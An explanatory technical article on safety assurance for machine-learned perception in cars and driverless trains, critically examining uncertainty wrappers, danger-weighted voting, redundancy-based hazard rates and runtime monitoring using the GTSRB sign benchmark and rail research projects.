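In the last stage, deployment, the team builds the model into the vehicle, tests the two together, and monitors whether the assumptions behind the earlier tests still hold. It also predicts the model's errors and designs the vehicle to tolerate them. In one example, a pedestrian detector can't reach its required accuracy of 80 percent on every frame, so the vehicle uses the majority result from several frames. This works only if the detector doesn't make the same errors in each frame.

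### A short argument for a speed-limit reader

Suppose a manufacturer sells a cruise control that adopts the speed limit it reads from signs, for use on German roads in daylight and under a driver's supervision. The main hazard is a reading higher than the posted limit, because the car would speed up. The table sets out a short safety argument, the main doubt about each step, and what GTSRB could contribute.

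| Step | What the manufacturer argues | Main doubt | Use of GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier reads at most one speed-limit sign in 10,000 as a higher limit | Whether that rate is low enough for the whole car | None |
| Context | German roads, daylight, this camera, a driver who can override | Drivers may not notice an error, and daylight may fade during a trip | Shows the right country and light, but through a 2010 camera |
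| Data | The pictures cover every condition on a list | The list may be incomplete | Development data, if the team justifies its relevance |
| Choice of network | This network did best of several on the internal test | The team may have tuned it to that test | Evidence for comparing designs |
| Verification | The final version read 30,000 new signs without such an error | The signs may not be typical, and some labels may be wrong | None, because developers have long known the test pictures |
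| Operation | The car discards doubtful readings and records them | The network may be confident when it is wrong | Development of the monitoring method |

GTSRB can't serve as verification data under AMLAS because it isn't hidden from developers, but a bad result on it would still be informative. The test has about 140 speed-limit signs. If the manufacturer's claim were true and those signs were typical of the car's roads, the car would have a 1.4 percent chance of misreading even one of them as a higher limit. One such error would therefore be good evidence against the claim. A result with no such errors would only show that the error rate is below about 2 percent, some 200 times the claimed rate.

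The argument covers only the classifier. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirement from the first stage is correct and leaves proof of that to the safety case for the whole vehicle. Even if the classifier met its requirement, the car could still adopt the speed limit from an exit sign that doesn't apply to it.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed the "uncertainty wrapper", which could support the last row of the table. This separate program estimates how likely each output of a network is to be wrong, without access to the network's internals. It accounts for three sources of error: the network's own limits, poor input such as a picture taken in rain, and use outside the intended conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests checking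 for the third by comparing the car's satellite position with the region the network is meant for.

For poor input, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the picture has strong motion blur. If it does, the next might be whether the lens is steamed up; if it doesn't, the next might be whether the sign is dirty. Each path ends in a "leaf", a group of pictures taken in similar conditions. The training algorithm picks the questions that best separate the pictures the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

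The developers then calibrate the tree by running new pictures through it, counting the network's errors in each leaf, and calculating an upper confidence bound on the error rate there. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf that matches the current conditions and reports its bound. At 99.9 percent confidence, a leaf with 200 independent pictures and no errors has a bound of 3.4 percent, and one with 1,000 pictures and no errors has a bound of 0.7 percent.

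Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested their method on GTSRB in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used the 1,307 sign sequences in the training set because the test set's images aren't in sequence. They used 522 sequences for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. GTSRB doesn't record weather or the state of the lens, so they added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, darkness, haze, backlight and dirt. For calibration and testing, they drew the combinations of disturbances from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. Each of those sequences appeared in 28 settings, with ten successive frames from each.

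The network misread 7.89 percent of the disturbed test frames. A majority vote over the frames so far cut this to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent by the tenth frame. The researchers also gave the tree information about the sequence, such as how many earlier answers agreed with the vote and how much certainty the wrapper had assigned to them. The wrapper could then guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 0.72 percent for 65.9 percent of the cases.

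They compared this wrapper with simpler ways of combining the estimates from several frames. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). The last column shows how far the estimates fell below the real error rate. Lower values are better for both measures.

| How to combine the estimates | Brier score | Overconfidence |
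|---|---|---|
| Multiply them, as if errors were independent | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Use the tree with sequence information | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the error probabilities of individual frames gave by far the most overconfident estimates, because it treats the errors as independent, and a steamed-up lens can make the network misread every frame of a sign. A manufacturer that used this method would believe its car was much safer than it is.

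The 0.72 percent bound is probably too optimistic in the same way. The researchers seem to have counted every calibration picture as an independent trial, although the roughly 110,000 pictures show only 392 signs. If errors depended entirely on the sign, the bound at the same confidence level would be 1.7 percent, even with no errors on any of the 392 signs.

The bound is also an average over a leaf, and the tree splits pictures by viewing conditions, not by sign class. The smallest GTSRB classes each make up about half a percent of the training pictures, so a network could misread every sign of one such class and still meet a bound of 0.72 percent.

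Even if the bound is right, it allows one wrong output in 139, so it can't support a claim of one in 10,000. The wrapper is more useful for deciding when to ignore a reading. A manufacturer could reuse this study's method but not its numbers, because it would have to calibrate the tree with pictures from its own camera in real weather. The car would also have to measure the rain or dirt, whereas the researchers knew how much of each they had added.

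### Votes weighted by danger

A car can also run several networks on each picture and combine their answers. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, give more influence to the networks whose errors are less dangerous. They assigned every possible confusion between two GTSRB signs a severity from 0 to 2:

- 0 means no safety risk, as when a network reads a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing.
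- 1 means a minor effect that is unlikely to cause an accident.
- 2 means a possible serious accident, as when a network reads a limit of 30 as 80.

The three levels score 0, 1 and 10 points. A network's risk score is its average number of points per picture, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that score. The researchers trained three designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They used half of the GTSRB test pictures to set the weights and the other half to measure the results. The weights came to 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573. They later repeated the experiment with a new random split. The table shows the number of severity-2 errors among about 6,315 pictures.

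| System | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 17 | 16 |
| Majority vote of the three networks | 17 | 16 |
| Sum of the networks' confidences, equal weights | 14 | 15 |
| Sum of the networks' confidences, weighted by danger | 11 | 14 |

The weighted system had the fewest severe errors in both splits, but its lead over equal weights was only three pictures in one and a single picture in the other. A sign contributes about 15 pictures to each half, so one sign could account for the whole difference. The researchers also seem to have split by picture rather than by sign, which would mean they set the weights on near-copies of the evaluation pictures.

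When each network voted for one class, EfficientNetB0 always decided the result because it had more than half of the total weight. Adding up the networks' confidences avoids this, because the other two can outweigh EfficientNetB0 when their confidence is high and its confidence is low.

Some of the severity ratings are doubtful. Reading a stop sign as a general danger sign scores 0, although the car might then drive into a junction without stopping. Reading a limit of 120 as 60 scores 10 points, the same as reading 60 as 120, which is more obviously dangerous. These ratings affect both the weights and the reported safety scores, so a manufacturer would need to justify each one for its own car. For instance, the rating for a misread limit should depend on whether the cruise control follows the detected limit.

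The networks' errors are not independent. Gao and colleagues did not test for this, but their results show it. On the first split, the three networks misread 5.83, 2.63 and 1.87 percent of the pictures. If these errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on about 0.31 percent of pictures, so the majority vote could not be wrong more often than that. It was wrong on 2.12 percent, about seven times as often, and did slightly worse than EfficientNetB0 alone. All three networks learned from the same pictures, so they probably misread many of the same test pictures.

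### A hazard rate for freight trains

Errors that coincide would do even more damage to the calculation behind the freight-train design described earlier. In that design, a module has two channels that each look for obstacles, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The train has three such modules and brakes as soon as any of them disagrees with the others. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the hazard rate as follows:

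- One channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04.
- Both channels of a module miss it with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- An obstacle or badly degraded input occurs twice in 24 hours, so the hazard rate is (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The resulting hazard rate is almost 300 times lower than the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the same formula, one module alone would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,300 times the target. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own inputs but also misses the target.) The 4 percent is an assumption, but a cautious one, because the researchers took from published reports that neither kind of channel gets below 2 percent today. Two demands a day also seems high for obstacles, but it includes events such as dense fog or a covered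 sensor.

The independence assumption matters far more than any of these inputs, because the calculation multiplies six miss rates together. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it, such as a person in dark clothes at dusk. The hazard rate would be (2/24) × 0.001, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. To stay within the target, shared misses must affect fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a shared miss.

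Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels are independent. For each picture, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's output. The tester then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related and, if they are, retrains the network or changes its structure. This test may not measure whether the channels fail together. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, even if they fail on different occasions, and channels that use different pixels could still both miss a grey object on grey ballast. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and the misses are independent, 10,000 independent pictures of obstacles should produce about 16 shared misses, so 100 would be clear evidence of dependence.

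Bad weather can affect all the cameras at once. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect dense fog or heavy snow, because the pictures lose all shapes or turn into noise, and the train then stops. Lighter fog is harder to handle, because the nearby track may look normal while a person 300 metres away is invisible.

To find out whether a network has a blind spot for some type of obstacle, they suggest sorting the obstacle pictures it recognises into classes. A tester draws random pictures from a large database until every class has come up. This is the coupon collector's problem, familiar to anyone who has tried to complete a set of collectable cards. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

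E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × …] dx

For ten equally common classes, E is about 29. The tester then adds an imaginary class of obstacles that the network can't recognise and works out how many draws would reveal it. If that class accounted for one in 1,000 obstacles, the tester would need about 3,000 pictures for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one example, which matches the rule of three. The method therefore needs a large and fair sample of obstacles on the track, and no public rail dataset provides one.

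Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence against random hardware faults, but that its redundancy rule doesn't cover errors from imperfect training. An assessor would have to accept their statistical argument as an addition to the standard. In their design, a false alarm from any one of the six channels stops the train. If each channel raised one false alarm every 1,000 hours, a train in continuous service would make a needless emergency stop about once a week.

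### safe.trAIn and SACRED

The German research project safe.trAIn aims to build a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on a driverless regional passenger train. Its published work describes how to construct one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) starts from a list of known weaknesses of learned systems. For each weakness, developers set goals, derive verifiable requirements, and choose methods and measurements to provide evidence. The train example covers three weaknesses that the paper describes as especially critical: inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data, and lack of robustness.

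To address inaccurate labels, a team might require that independent annotators find at most one unlabelled person in 1,000 test images. The rule-based check of the OSDaR23 labels could not show this, because it can't find unlabelled people. Building the argument around a list of weaknesses makes it harder for a team to collect only favourable results, but, as with a hazard checklist, nobody can show that the list is complete.

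*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from safe.trAIn, treats safety assurance as a cycle in which the team repeatedly develops, verifies and assesses the detector. It calls the safety of driverless trains in complex situations on unrestricted lines "still unsolved in general".

Hunter and colleagues are developing SACRED, a seven-step method for deriving safety measures for automated railways. Their main example is a hypothetical, fully automated version of Berlin's suburban railway, the S-Bahn. SACRED starts from the hazards of a particular environment, and what counts as safe depends on where the train is and what it is doing. A team using this approach could set separate data requirements for each situation, such as data on people near the platform edge when a train is entering a station and on distant signals when it is running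 at full speed.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* applies part of SACRED. It describes a route as a series of states, such as cruising or braking, and uses "milestones" to mark the change from one to the next. For example, when a platform edge appears, the train should start its approach to the station. The researchers drove a route near Newcastle 25 times in a train simulator and had a model predict the next power or brake input. A railway professional decided how much each kind of information, such as speed or the current limit, should count in each state. While cruising, the model predicted about 80 percent of the inputs correctly, compared with 65 to 75 percent for a model that weighted all information equally. When the model was also given the previous input, it predicted about 90 percent correctly.

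The experiment modestly supports the idea that context helps. The researchers tuned the weights for the best results on one simulated route, and they gave the model exact speeds and signal information, so the experiment did not test perception. They have not yet found a reliable way for a real train to detect that it has passed a milestone.

### When the data are unrepresentative

The main objection to all these methods is that a complete safety argument can rest on unrepresentative images. AMLAS sets no minimum number of signs and has no measure of how closely the data must match real road conditions. It requires a justification for every gap, and an assessor decides whether that justification is good enough. A team could complete all six stages using images from a few sunny days and arguing that the weather doesn't matter.

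Defenders of these methods can reply that a safety argument doesn't have to rest on test data alone. A manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that it needs data for fewer conditions, but the car must then detect when it leaves the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a daylight pedestrian detector in a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This works well for light or location, which are easy to measure, but detecting that a sign belongs to a class missing from the training data is much harder. A driverless train has nobody to hand control to, so it has to slow down or stop instead.

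Runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates, can catch some errors that testing missed. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tried this on a simulated train whose AI recognises signals. One safeguard stops the train if the AI detects no signal where one is known to be. Another, a "certificate checker", is meant to reject false detections.

Without either safeguard, the train was safe in 100 percent of runs, but only because the AI repeatedly detected stop signals that weren't there and the train made no progress. When the researchers used the known signal positions, between 63.0 and 82.8 percent of runs were safe, depending on the rest of the set-up. A train could still pass a stop signal that the AI had failed to recognise. The researchers partly blame their detection model, which made many errors. On this evidence, monitoring can't make up for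 a poor detector, though it can add protection to a good one.

A monitor can check detected signals against their known positions because signals don't move, but no map shows where a person will step onto the track. An uncertainty wrapper doesn't fill this gap either, because it estimates how uncertain a network's outputs are, and a detector produces no output for a person it misses. Monitoring therefore complements testing better for signs and signals than for obstacles.

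For obstacle detection, Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it is much less likely than a second camera to miss a person in dark clothes at dusk. The manufacturer would still have to measure how often the camera and the added sensors miss the same obstacles, ideally by testing in conditions that affect both.

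Staged deployment addresses the objection most directly because it collects data from the actual roads or rail lines. Hawkins and colleagues describe shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while another, stable system remains in use. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 50 speed-limit signs a day and record how the new system reads them. People would only need to check the readings that disagree with the map, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that the map shares. Many of the 50,000 daily readings would be of the same signs, but in different weather and light.

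Trains on ordinary lines meet too few obstacles for this to work as well, so a railway would have to stage most encounters and use the shadow period mainly to count false alarms. In both cases, developers will want to retrain the system on the errors they find, and the next version will need new verification data.
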